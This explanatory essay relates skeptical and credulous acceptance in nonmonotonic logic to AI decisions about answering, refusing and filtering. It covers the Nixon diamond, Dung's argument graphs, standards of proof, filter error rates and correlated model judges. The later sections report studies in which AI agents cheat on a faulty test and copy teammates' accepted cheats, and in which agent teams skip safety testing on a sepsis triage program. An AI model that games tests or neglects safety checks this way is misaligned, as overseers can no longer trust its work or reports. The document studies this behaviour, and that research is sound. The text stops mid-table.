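# Skeptical and credulous acceptance in AI decisions: acting on what every reasonable view supports or on what some reasonable view supports

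## Conflicting defaults and the two ways to accept a conclusion

Skeptical acceptance and credulous acceptance are two rules for drawing conclusions when reasonable views of the same case conflict. A skeptical reasoner accepts only the claims that every one of those views supports, while a credulous reasoner accepts any claim that at least one of them supports. For example, a doctor following the skeptical rule acts on a diagnosis only when every specialist agrees with it, but a doctor following the credulous rule will act on it if at least one competent specialist holds it. Both terms are technical, and a credulous reasoner need not be gullible, since the views themselves have to be reasonable.

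Both rules come from nonmonotonic logic, a family of formal systems that AI researchers began to build in the late 1970s. These systems model defeasible reasoning, in which people draw conclusions they aren't certain of and stay ready to retract them. *Nonmonotonic Logic* (Straßer, 2025) includes examples of such reasoning from the interpretation of experiments, medical diagnosis and everyday practical life.

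Much everyday reasoning relies on defaults, which are rules that hold normally but allow exceptions, such as "birds fly". Someone who hears that Tweety is a bird will conclude that Tweety flies. If they then learn that Tweety is a penguin, they have to withdraw that conclusion, even though it was reasonable given what they knew before. Classical logic doesn't allow this, because whatever follows from a set of premises still follows when the set grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) calls this property Monotony. In *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, Reiter (1979) treated default conclusions as beliefs that later observations may well modify or overturn, so a logic of defaults has to give up Monotony.

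Defaults can also conflict with one another. Birds normally fly, but penguins, which are birds, normally do not. The accepted resolution is to follow the rule about penguins because it is more specific. Other conflicts can be resolved by preferring the more reliable source or the later law. The choice between skeptical and credulous acceptance arises when no such principle resolves the conflict.

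### The Nixon diamond

The standard example of a leftover conflict is Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. Quakers are normally pacifists, and Republicans normally are not. Neither group is a subclass of the other, so specificity doesn't settle whether Nixon is a pacifist.

Horty (2002), in *Skepticism and floating conclusions*, writes the case out in Reiter's default logic. Let Q, R and P stand for "Nixon is a Quaker", "Nixon is a Republican" and "Nixon is a pacifist", and let ¬ mean "not". A theory in this logic has two parts, a set W of facts and a set D of defaults. A default has the form (γ : θ) / τ, which means: given γ, and as long as nothing contradicts θ, infer τ. The Nixon theory is then

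- W = {Q, R}
- D = {(Q : P) / P, (R : ¬P) / ¬P}

An extension of such a theory is, roughly, one internally consistent set of conclusions that a reasoner reaches by applying as many defaults as possible. The exact definition is deliberately circular. It provides a test for whether a candidate set E is an extension, but no method for finding one. The test builds a set from the facts in W by repeatedly adding everything that follows logically from what is already there, together with the conclusion τ of every default whose γ is already there and whose θ does not conflict with E. If the finished set equals E, then E is an extension.

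For Nixon there are four candidates to test, one for each combination of defaults that might apply.

1. Guess the facts plus P. The Quaker default applies, since nothing in the guess contradicts P. The Republican default requires that nothing contradict ¬P, and P does, so it stays idle. The construction yields the facts plus P, which was the guess. This is an extension, E₁.
2. Guess the facts plus ¬P. The same reasoning, with the defaults exchanged, gives a second extension, E₂.
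3. Guess the facts alone. Nothing in this guess contradicts P or ¬P, so both defaults fire and the construction yields a contradiction. The guess fails.
4. Guess the facts plus both P and ¬P. Now each default meets a contradiction and neither fires. The construction yields only the facts, and the guess fails again.

So there are exactly two extensions, one in which Nixon is a pacifist and one in which he is not. A set that leaves the question open fails the third test, because an extension must include the conclusion of every default that can be applied. Any suspension of judgment therefore has to come from how the reasoner uses the extensions afterwards.

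### Three rules for several extensions

Horty considers three things a reasoner might do at that point. With E ranging over the extensions of a theory (W, D), they are:

- **Choice.** Pick one extension E and accept everything in it.
- **Credulous acceptance.** Accept A if A ∈ E for at least one extension E. The accepted set is the union of the extensions.
- **Skeptical acceptance.** Accept A if A ∈ E for every extension E. The accepted set is the intersection of the extensions.

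All three accept Q and R but differ on pacifism. Under choice, the reasoner believes either P or ¬P, depending on the pick. The credulous set contains both P and ¬P, and the skeptical set contains neither. The encyclopedia describes credulous conclusions as those a rational reasoner *may* hold and skeptical conclusions as those it *must* hold.

Horty groups choice and credulous acceptance as "credulous" policies, as is common in the literature, but they behave quite differently. Choice always leaves the reasoner with a coherent position. Horty thinks it is a sensible policy, and one that people often follow when they settle into a consistent point of view while knowing that others were available. However, it doesn't give a single set of conclusions that follow from the theory, because two reasoners with the same information may pick differently, and so may the same reasoner at different times.

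Credulous acceptance gives a single set, which in the Nixon example contains both P and ¬P, but not "P and ¬P", because no extension contains that conjunction. The set is therefore not closed under logical consequence, meaning that some sentences follow from its members but do not belong to it. Adding those sentences would not repair the set. It would then contain every sentence in the language, because in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction. The contradiction comes entirely from pooling the two extensions, since the original facts about Nixon were consistent.

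Skeptical acceptance avoids both problems. If B follows from claims that belong to every extension, then every extension contains B, because each contains everything that follows from its own members. B is therefore in the intersection too. The intersection is also consistent, because it is part of each extension and any part of a consistent set is consistent. Horty concludes that, of the three rules, only the skeptical one holds real promise as a definition of what follows from a theory, though the same paper questions how the rule should treat claims that the extensions support for incompatible reasons.

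Horty also works through a tidier version of the credulous rule, which puts a marker in front of each conclusion, so that B(A) means "there is good reason to believe A". The rule adds B(A) to the facts whenever A belongs to some extension, then adds whatever follows. For Nixon this gives B(P) and B(¬P), which don't contradict each other, just as there can be evidence both for a defendant's guilt and for the defendant's innocence. The resulting set is closed under logical consequence, and it is consistent whenever the facts are. But it doesn't settle whether to conclude that Nixon is a pacifist. It only shows that there is good reason to think so and good reason to think not, which the reasoner presumably knew already. Still, such a list can be what a person needs before making a decision. According to the encyclopedia, the main purpose of credulous reasoning is to lay out the possible conclusions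 so that people can use their preferences and values to narrow them down.

Some theories have no extension. A single default that infers ¬θ on the condition that nothing contradicts θ is enough to cause this, because applying the default destroys the condition for applying it. Every sentence is then trivially "in every extension", so the skeptical rule accepts everything, while the credulous rule accepts nothing. When each default's conclusion is the same sentence as its condition, as with the two defaults about Nixon, there is always at least one extension, so the credulous rule accepts everything the skeptical rule accepts.

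A second oddity can occur even when extensions exist. A skeptical reasoner who confirms one conclusion may have to give up another. Suppose there are no facts and the only defaults are "normally θ" and "given θ or γ, normally not θ". The one extension contains θ, and therefore also "θ or γ", so a skeptical reasoner accepts both. If the reasoner then confirms "θ or γ" and adds it as a fact, the second default can apply without relying on θ. This creates a second extension in which θ is false, so the skeptical reasoner has to give up θ.

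### Where the terms come from

The distinction is older than the terms skeptical and credulous. Horty finds it implicit in Reiter's paper on default logic and explicit in the work of Drew McDermott, who called the two styles brave and cautious, terms still in use. The term "choice" comes from the logician David Makinson. *A Clash of Intuitions*, a 1987 paper by Touretzky, Horty and Thomason, introduced skeptical and credulous in comparing systems that reason about classes, subclasses and their exceptions. The word skeptical refers to the ancient skeptics, who drew no conclusion when someone could give a reason for the opposite one. The paper's credulous reasoner tries to conclude as much as possible and keeps its extensions separate, so that contradictory conclusions never appear in the same extension.

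Their skeptical reasoner, however, built one cautious set of conclusions directly instead of computing all the extensions and intersecting them, and the results can differ. Suppose that pacifists are normally anti-military, that football fans normally are not, and that Nixon is a football fan. The simple 1987 reasoner reaches no conclusion about whether Nixon is a pacifist, so it has no argument that he is anti-military. Nothing then counters the argument from football, and the reasoner concludes that he is not anti-military. Intersecting the extensions would not support that conclusion, because in some extensions he is a pacifist and anti-military. Touretzky and colleagues saw this problem and suggested that it might be better to let the doubt about Nixon's pacifism extend to whether he is anti-military. Researchers still discuss the two approaches, under the names direct and indirect skepticism.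 *Diverging Approaches to Skeptical Inference in Non-monotonic Reasoning* (Morales Delgado, 2024) does so using the Nixon diamond. Below, skeptical acceptance means agreement among all the views unless otherwise stated.

### Arguments that attack one another

A second formal setting omits defaults and keeps only the conflicts. In *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, Dung (1995) represents a dispute as a graph in which each point is an argument and each arrow is an attack by one argument on another. The analysis then does not use the content of the arguments.

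Dung's opening example is a quarrel between two people whose countries are at war. The first speaker blames the other government for blocking negotiations, because it does not recognise the first speaker's government (argument i₁). The second speaker replies that the non-recognition is mutual (argument a). The first speaker adds that the other government is a terrorist government, which would justify not recognising it (argument i₂). Here i₁ and a attack each other, i₂ attacks a, and nothing attacks i₂.

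Dung then defines which sets of arguments a rational person could hold.

- A set is *conflict-free* if no member attacks another member or itself. {i₁, i₂} passes and {i₁, a} fails.
- A set is *admissible* if it is conflict-free and strikes back at every attacker: whenever an outside argument attacks a member, some member attacks that argument. {i₁} is admissible, because its only attacker is a and i₁ attacks a in return. {a} is not, because it has no reply to i₂.
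- A *preferred extension* is an admissible set that cannot grow any further and remain admissible. Here there is just one, {i₁, i₂}.
- The *grounded extension* comes from a step-by-step construction. Begin with the empty set, add every argument whose attackers the current set already attacks, and repeat until nothing changes. The first round brings in i₂, which has no attackers. The second brings in i₁, because i₂ has dealt with a. The third adds nothing, so the grounded extension is also {i₁, i₂}.

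In Dung's theory, preferred extensions capture credulous reasoning and the grounded extension captures skeptical reasoning. The two coincide in the quarrel, but they differ if it ends one remark earlier, before i₂. That leaves two arguments that attack each other, as in Dung's version of the Nixon diamond. Each argument defends itself by attacking the other, so there are two preferred extensions, {i₁} and {a}. The grounded extension is empty because its construction starts from unattacked arguments, and here there are none.

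An argument in an admissible set may defend itself, but an argument enters the grounded extension only once its attackers are all attacked by arguments already in it. The first to enter are the arguments with no attackers. Dung proves that the grounded extension is the smallest admissible set that contains every argument it can defend. Every preferred extension is also such a set, so each one contains the grounded extension.

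The grounded extension can be strictly smaller than the set of arguments that all preferred extensions share. Let b and c attack each other, let both attack d, and let d attack e. The preferred extensions are {b, e} and {c, e}, so a reasoner who accepts what they share accepts e. The grounded extension is empty because every argument has an attacker, which leaves no undisputed argument to start from. The two preferred extensions agree on e but disagree about whether b or c defends it. This is close to what logicians call a floating conclusion, a claim that every view supports for reasons that contradict one another. Grounded reasoning is thus more cautious than skeptical acceptance over the preferred extensions, because it accepts only undisputed arguments and those they ultimately defend.

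### One request, two sound assessments

A logician can leave Nixon's pacifism open indefinitely, but a system that has to act cannot. For example, a user who claims to defend a hospital's computer network might ask an AI model how a piece of malware gets past antivirus programs. On one assessment, the model should answer, because network defenders need to understand attacks and such questions are normally fine. On another, it should decline, because the explanation would be equally useful to an attacker and the model can't check who is asking. Both assessments get the facts right, and neither default is more specific than the other, so the case has the same structure as the Nixon diamond, with "answering is acceptable" in place of P.

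With the same evidence and the same assessments, the developer's rule for when the model may answer can change the outcome. The user gets no explanation if every sound assessment must find answering acceptable, but gets one if a single sound assessment is enough. Under choice, where the model adopts one assessment and acts on it, the outcome depends on which one it happens to adopt.

The skeptical rule could leave the question about Nixon open, but here the model still has to respond to the message, even though the rule accepts neither "answering is acceptable" nor "answering is not acceptable". The developer therefore has to supply a fallback for this case, such as refusing or asking the user for more detail. If the fallback is to proceed anyway, the skeptical model will send the same explanation as the credulous one.

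## How the two rules swap when the question is reversed, and what errors each makes

Suppose the developer wants the model that received the malware question to be skeptical. The developer could have it answer only if answering is safe according to every sound assessment, or refuse only if answering is unsafe according to every sound assessment. Both versions apply the skeptical rule, but to opposite claims. Answering is safe according to one assessment and unsafe according to the other, so the first version refuses and the second answers.

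This happens because denying an "every" produces a "some". It is false that every view says "safe" exactly when at least one view does not say it. If each view takes a side, that view says "unsafe", which gives two equivalences:

- Every view says "safe" if and only if no view says "unsafe".
- Some view says "safe" if and only if not every view says "unsafe".

A system that is skeptical about safety is therefore credulous about danger, so one reasonable warning is enough to stop it. The reverse holds for a system that is skeptical about danger, which will go ahead on one reasonable assurance of safety. *Cognitive Argumentation and the Suppression Task* (2020), which models everyday human reasoning as a contest of arguments, builds this reversal into its definitions by calling a conclusion skeptical when it is credulous and no acceptable argument supports its opposite. The reversal is also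 useful in computation, since a single opposing view refutes a claim of unanimity. The procedure in *Dialogue-based Explanations for Logical Reasoning using Structured Argumentation* (2025) tests whether an argument is skeptically acceptable by finding an admissible set that contains it, then checking that no admissible set contains an attacker of that set.

Both equivalences hold only if every view includes a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe". A reviewer who never examined a risk gives neither verdict on it, so it can be false that every reviewer said "safe" even though none said "unsafe". Somebody then has to decide whether silence counts as approval.

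To specify exactly how cautious a system is, a developer therefore has to state the claim the system tests, the rule it applies, and what it does if it does not accept the claim. In the table below, the system acts if it accepts "acting is safe" and holds back if it accepts "acting is unsafe".

| Claim tested | Rule | Fallback | Result when the views split |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Acting is safe" | Skeptical | Hold back | Holds back |
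| "Acting is unsafe" | Credulous | Act | Holds back |
| "Acting is safe" | Credulous | Hold back | Acts |
| "Acting is unsafe" | Skeptical | Act | Acts |
| "Acting is safe" | Skeptical | Ask a person | Asks |

The two policies that hold back when the views split also agree when the views are unanimous, so they are the same policy in different words. The same is true of the two that act. Someone who hears only that a system is "skeptical" can't tell whether it will act or hold back when the views split.

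### When acting and holding back both risk harm

Holding back can do harm. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, had AI agents build a program that decides whether to treat intensive-care patients for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, or discharge them. Treatment costs $4,000 per patient, discharge costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The agents had two goals: to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. They could not meet both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27 people. Treating those 27 brings the average across all 100 patients to $1,080, even before adding the cost of the other 73.

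The task counts unnecessary treatment only as an expense, but suppose the treatment could also seriously injure a patient who doesn't have sepsis. If a patient's record is ambiguous, one reasonable view may be that the patient has sepsis, so discharge is unsafe, and another that the patient doesn't, so treatment is unsafe. The skeptical rule then accepts neither "it is safe to treat" nor "it is safe to discharge", and the credulous rule accepts both, so neither rule helps choose between treatment and discharge.

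Reversing the question doesn't help either, because "safe to treat" and "safe to discharge" can both be false, even on a single view. The hospital could run another test, but a patient with untreated sepsis may get worse in the meantime. The hospital's fallback therefore decides whether every patient on whom the views split is treated or sent home, and a doctor could describe either policy as cautious.

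### Burdens and standards of proof

Courts have the same problem, since a judge can't leave a verdict open indefinitely. They solve it with the burden of proof, which determines who loses if a claim falls short. In a criminal trial, the prosecution carries the burden, so the defendant is acquitted if it fails to prove guilt. The standard of proof separately sets how much support the claim needs. A court that requires proof of guilt beyond reasonable doubt is close to skeptical about guilt. It is therefore close to credulous about innocence, because one reasonable account in which the defendant is innocent is enough for an acquittal.

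Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2007), in *Argumentation and Standards of Proof*, compare several attempts to define such standards formally. One is the Carneades framework of Thomas Gordon and Douglas Walton, which has four:

- **Scintilla of evidence:** at least one defensible argument supports the claim.
- **Preponderance of evidence:** the strongest defensible argument for the claim outweighs the strongest defensible argument against it.
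- **Dialectical validity:** at least one defensible argument supports the claim, and no argument against it is defensible.
- **Beyond reasonable doubt:** the same, and in addition every argument for the claim is defensible.

Atkinson and Bench-Capon then match standards of proof to Dung's graphs of arguments and attacks. They suggest that an argument meets the scintilla standard if it is in at least one preferred extension, is established beyond reasonable doubt if it is in all of them, and is established beyond doubt if it is in the grounded extension. On this mapping, credulous acceptance is the weakest standard of proof, and skeptical acceptance is a strong one but not the strongest. Nothing in the graph corresponds to the balance of probabilities, the usual standard in civil cases, because Dung's attacks have no strengths and so give no grounds for preferring one extension to another.

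Probabilities could fill that gap. If two arguments attack each other and have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the extensions built on them take the same probabilities, and a court could accept whatever has a probability above one half. Atkinson and Bench-Capon doubt that such numbers are normally available, and prefer to settle each conflict with a further argument about which source deserves more trust.

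They illustrate this with *Young v. Hitchens*, an English case of 1844. Young, a commercial fisherman, had almost closed his net around some fish when Hitchens sailed into the gap and caught them. To the real case they add an invented dispute over whether Young's nets were breaking, in which case the fish might have escaped anyway. Young was a professional and presumably looked after his nets, while Hitchens had an interest in saying otherwise. They think this is enough to accept Young's account in a civil case. It might not be enough in a criminal one, because somebody could still believe Hitchens. The evidence and the possible views are the same in both courts, and only the standard differs. (Young lost the real case on a point of law.)

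A fallback also doesn't have to favor one side completely. In *Popov v. Hayashi*, a 2002 California case, two baseball fans claimed a ball that Barry Bonds had hit for a record home run. Popov had it in the webbing of his glove when a crowd knocked him down, and Hayashi picked it up. The judge found that nobody would ever know whether Popov would have held on to it, and ordered the two men to sell the ball and split the proceeds.

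### Error rates for independent judges

A policy's error rate depends on the error rates of the individual judges. Engineers worked out how to calculate this for sensor networks, in which each sensor reports whether it detects a signal and a central unit combines the reports. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) describes the standard rules for combining them, including the OR rule, which requires only one positive report, and the AND rule, which requires every report to be positive. Both are special cases of the k-out-of-n rule, which requires at least k positive reports from n sensors.

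The same rules apply to filters that screen requests to an AI model. Suppose each of n filters flags a given kind of request with probability q, independently of the others. The probability that at least k of them flag it is

P(at least k flags) = Σ C(n, j) · qʲ · (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j from k to n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j filters out of n. For k = 1 this reduces to 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, and for k = n it is qⁿ. Putting in the rate at which a filter flags harmless requests gives the system's false-alarm rate. Putting in the rate at which it flags harmful ones gives the system's detection rate.

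Take five filters, each of which flags 1% of harmless requests and 80% of harmful ones.

| Flags needed to block | Harmless requests blocked, per million | Harmful requests caught | Harmful requests missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 49,010 | 99.97% | 0.03% |
| 2 of 5 | 980 | 99.3% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 5 | 10 | 94.2% | 5.8% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05 | 73.7% | 26.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.0001 | 32.8% | 67.2% |

Blocking a request when any filter flags it is skeptical about safety, since a request gets through only if all five filters pass it. This rule misses almost no harmful requests but blocks 4.9% of harmless ones. Blocking only when all five filters flag a request is skeptical about danger. This rule almost never blocks a harmless request, but it lets through two-thirds of the harmful ones, far more than one filter alone. *Average Error Probability in Wireless Sensor Networks with Imperfect Sensing and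 Communication* (2015) proves that under the OR rule, where any one sensor can raise the alarm, a single mistaken sensor is enough to cause a false alarm, but a miss requires all of them to be mistaken. The reverse holds under the AND rule, where all the sensors must agree to raise it.

Rules between the skeptical and credulous extremes often do better than both. Suppose 1,000 out of a million requests are harmful. The any-flag rule catches practically all of the harmful requests but also blocks about 49,000 harmless ones, so 98% of what it blocks is harmless. Requiring three flags catches 942 of the harmful requests and blocks about 10 harmless ones. Whether the drop in false refusals is worth letting another 58 harmful requests through depends on how much worse a miss is than a false refusal.

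When the judges are independent and equally reliable, the best way to combine their flags is a k-out-of-n rule, which depends only on the number of flags, as *Theoretical Bounds in Minimax Decentralized Hypothesis Testing* (2013) notes. When some judges are more reliable than others, a weighted count does better. *IR-UWB Detection and Fusion Strategies using Multiple Detector Types* (2015) describes one that uses each detector's detection and false-alarm rates, which the system must know.

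### The unilateralist's curse

A group can end up with a credulous rule that no one chose. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Publishing the discovery could help people develop defenses, or help someone build a weapon. Most of the group think publishing is too risky, but one scientist disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and the details are soon widely known.

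All the scientists in the story want what is best for everyone, but each can act alone, so the group acts whenever its most optimistic member favors acting. If each of N agents has an independent probability p of mistaking a harmful initiative for a good one, the probability that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. With five agents and p = 10%, that is 41%.

Bostrom and colleagues derive p from a model in which each agent's estimate is the true value of the initiative plus a random error. If the errors follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the true value is −1, each agent misjudges the initiative as beneficial about 16% of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one acts is about 50%. Although the individual errors are unbiased, the group is biased toward action because the highest estimate decides, and the highest of several estimates tends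 to be too high.

The paper's scenario amounts to credulous acceptance by a group, though the paper doesn't use the logicians' terms. The initiative goes ahead if at least one member's view supports it. Each scientist might be careful and privately demand strong evidence, but the group is still credulous because any one of them can act alone.

Giving every member a veto produces the opposite error, which is blocking good proposals. Any permanent member of the UN Security Council can block a resolution, so the most pessimistic estimate decides. If each of the five members independently rejects a good resolution 10% of the time, at least one of them blocks it 41% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the unilateralist's curse "with merely the sign reversed".

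They propose a principle of conformity, under which people in such a situation make themselves less likely to act, or to veto, alone. One way to follow it is to share information and deliberate. Another is for each agent to require a higher estimate before acting. In one version of their model, the best threshold is 0.54 standard deviations of the error for two agents and 1 for four. A third way is to let the group decide, or one member of it, even an arbitrary one such as the tallest. Letting one member decide applies the rule of choice to a group, and with the five agents above it cuts the chance of wrongly acting from 41% to 10%. A majority vote cuts it to 0.9%.

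The main objection is historical. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with the same access presumably thought leaking was wrong. Bostrom and colleagues admit it is "not at all clear" that following their principle throughout history would have done more good than harm. But they answer that successful mavericks may be easier to remember, and that unilateral action may have usefully offset other strong pressures toward conformity in past societies. An online reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, treats their admission as a concession that the historical record does not support them.

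The 41% applies only to initiatives that are actually harmful, so it can't settle this dispute. If an initiative is good and each of the five agents wrongly rejects it 10% of the time, all five reject it only once in 100,000 cases. Whether a group should let its members act alone therefore depends on how many of their possible initiatives are harmful, and how harmful those are.

### Judges who share errors

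All these figures assume that the judges make their mistakes independently, but AI judges don't. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine language models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When the nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if their errors were independent.

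Kohli summarizes the loss as an effective number of votes, k / (1 + (k − 1)r), where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and r = 0.391, the panel is equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. As k grows, the formula levels off at 1/r, so adding more similar judges could never raise the total above about 2.6. People themselves disagree about some of the sentence pairs, so a few of the "errors" may be defensible minority readings. But the panel did no better when judging which of two responses is preferable, where it was equivalent to 2.0 votes.

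Other panels show the same pattern. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to judge product data and estimated that they were worth about 2.6 independent votes. Errors correlated at 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so mixing families helps but does not make the judges independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth 3.51 independent votes, even when all ten agreed.

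Suppose the five filters act as a single filter 39% of the time and independently otherwise. The correlation between any two of them is then 0.39, about the level that Kohli measured. The any-flag rule now misses 7.8% of harmful requests instead of 0.03%. The three-flag rule catches 89% instead of 94%, and its false alarms rise from 10 per million harmless requests to about 3,900. The more alike the filters become, the closer every rule comes to performing like a single filter. Adding a copy of an existing judge never changes whether the judges are unanimous, but anyone who counts the copy as a separate vote will trust the result too much.

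### Agents that copy one another or leave the checking to others

Judges can also lose their independence by watching one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete as specified. Only 7% of agents working alone cheated. If five such agents acted independently, at least one would cheat 30% of the time, but all five would cheat only about twice in a million trials.

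The agents influenced one another once they could see each other's work. When a shared record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too. If one agent's cheat is accepted and four others each have a 94% chance of copying it, all four will copy it 78% of the time. A majority vote protects a group against one mistaken member, but it gives little protection if the others adopt the mistake before they vote.

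In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. After honest agents warned against the cheat in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the record carried no label, compared with 82% when the cheat was labelled "accepted". Vaid suggests that agents treat the label as permission, and recommends that systems accept code only after it passes hidden tests.

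Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, where 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But no agents in those networks cheated on the next problem. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and most used a single OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model tested, never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

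Even without copying, a team can fail because each member assumes someone else is checking. Suppose each of five reviewers would spot 80% of harmful cases but looks at only one in four. Each then catches 20%, and the chance that at least one of them catches a given case is 67%, compared with 80% for a single reviewer who always looked.

Srinivasan and colleagues found this kind of diffused responsibility in the sepsis task. They compared a single agent with a team of agents in which a project manager divided the work among eight programmers. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and small for the remaining two. Teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it was missing patients, and to try to fix it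 once they noticed. Across the models, these three behaviors statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. They explained much less in a second task, building a news recommender.

Adding reviewers did not reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a designated safety lead, an agent responsible for the whole system and free to change any part of it. The ordinary team treated a danger that nobody had looked for as no danger and let the program go ahead, whereas a safety lead had the job of looking. On the sepsis task, this remedy brought teams back to roughly the single agent's level of safety. On the recommender task, it brought them within a few points of that level for every model except Claude Opus 4.6, which remained 8 points short.

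## Which views count as reasonable

Adding reviewers to a panel changes what each rule accepts, even if no reviewer makes a mistake. Let V be a set of views, and let V′ contain the same views and some more.

- If every view in V′ supports a claim, every view in V supports it too, so V′ gives the skeptical rule nothing new to accept.
- If some view in V supports a claim, that view is also in V′, so V′ takes nothing away from the credulous rule.

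An extra view can therefore only shrink what the skeptical rule accepts and enlarge what the credulous rule accepts.

Suppose four reviewers assess an AI model for use in a clinic. All four think it can safely book appointments, and two think it can also safely answer questions about side effects. The skeptical rule permits booking, and the credulous rule permits both. Then a fifth reviewer joins. She opposes booking because it requires an internet connection and she distrusts any connected system, but she would let the model prescribe drugs offline without a doctor. The skeptical rule now permits nothing, and the credulous rule permits booking, answering side-effect questions and prescribing.

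If every logically possible view counted as reasonable, an AI following the skeptical rule would accept only what follows logically from the facts, and one following the credulous rule would accept anything consistent with them. To be useful, both rules need some way to exclude most possible views.

Learning a fact, unlike adding a view, can eliminate views. If a reasoner learns for certain that Nixon is a pacifist, only one of the two extensions remains, and the reasoner can accept more under the skeptical rule than before.

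### Ranking the defaults

Logicians usually limit the set of reasonable views by ranking defaults, so that fewer conflicts between defaults produce extra extensions. The best-known ranking is specificity, which has a strong and a weak form. Under strong specificity, the default about the narrower class takes priority only if every member of that class belongs to the broader one, as every penguin is a bird. Under weak specificity, it also takes priority if members of the narrower class only normally belong to the broader one. For example, students are normally adults and adults normally have jobs, but students normally don't, so the default about students takes priority.

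A ranking of single defaults still doesn't settle conflicts between chains of them. One proposal, the weakest-link principle, compares the lowest-ranked step in each chain. Another, the "greedy" procedure, always applies the highest-ranked rule available at that moment. Both can give odd results. Suppose an AI agent is tidying a client database under three rules:

- The user's rule, which ranks lowest, is to delete old records when tidying.
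- The operator's rule, which ranks second, is not to email clients when tidying.
- The developer's rule, which ranks highest, is to email clients after deleting their records.

A greedy agent can't apply the developer's rule at the start because it hasn't deleted anything yet. It adopts the ban on email and then deletes the records, but now the developer's rule conflicts with the ban. The agent therefore breaks the highest-ranked rule to keep a lower one. The weakest-link principle gives the same result, because the chain that ends in sending emails depends on the user's low-ranked rule.

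Logicians disagree about rules with this structure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gerhard Brewka and Thomas Eiter reject the greedy answer and would in effect send the emails. James Delgrande and Torsten Schaub think such rules are incoherent, while Horty gives them a coherent reading that also favors sending the emails. So even a complete ranking may not determine which view counts as reasonable.

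An exception can also lead a very cautious reasoner to doubt too much. Penguins are exceptional birds because they don't fly, and the reasoner might therefore doubt that they have wings. Logicians call this the drowning problem. Robert Koons proposes doubting only the properties causally related to flight.

### Cut-offs, competence and duplicates

A second way to decide which views count as reasonable is to assign each view a probability and exclude those below a cut-off. Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter, and separately Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, have proposed cautious AI agents that use such cut-offs. But the result depends on how finely someone divides the views. Suppose the cut-off is 5% and there is a 12% chance that a file is malicious. The single view "the file is malicious" is kept, but if someone divides it into three equally likely views, one for each type of malware, each has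 a probability of 4% and all three are excluded. A cut-off also ignores the stakes, so it excludes a 4% chance of a catastrophe just as it excludes a 4% chance of a typing error.

The usual filter for human judges is competence, but competent people can disagree a great deal. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety to score AI-written research proposals. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. A panel of four with that rate of agreement would be unanimous on roughly one pair of proposals in six.

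After discussion, agreement with researchers outside the pair was 49%, no higher than before. It rose to 68% when Baig and colleagues kept only the post-discussion judgments in which a researcher reported strong confidence. Also requiring the two proposals' scores to differ by at least two points out of five raised it to 83%, but left only 19 of the 353 post-discussion comparisons. This filtering was reasonable for a benchmark, which needs labels that other experts would share. A safety panel that filtered its members' opinions this way would discard a hesitant reviewer's half-formed worry, even though that reviewer may be the only one to have noticed a problem.

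In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated AI-generated ideas derived from their own papers and favored those that resembled their own ideas. If a panel admits a view only when established experts endorse it, unfamiliar views will probably be admitted less often, whatever their merits.

Merging near-duplicates would fix the malware example, because the three 4% views would become one view at 12%. But merging can also discard a verdict, since two reviewers may agree on nine points out of ten and differ on the one that the decision depends on. It is safer to merge only views that give the same verdict on every claim at issue. As with copied judges, this doesn't affect the skeptical and credulous rules, but it can change the result of a cut-off or a vote.

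### Zombie arguments

Sometimes the dispute is over whether an argument that nobody accepts can still block another. Suppose an AI agent has downloaded a software update from the vendor's official site. The file's checksum, a short code computed from its contents, doesn't match the one the vendor published. Five defaults apply:

1. A file with the wrong checksum is normally the result of tampering.
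2. A file from the official site is normally free of tampering.
3. A file from the official site is normally one that the vendor has tested.
4. A tested file is normally safe to install.
5. A file that someone has tampered with is normally unsafe to install.

They give rise to four arguments that matter here.

| Argument | Steps | In conflict with |
|---|---|---|
| a | Wrong checksum, so tampering | b |
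| b | Official site, so no tampering | a, z |
| c | Official site, so tested, so safe | z |
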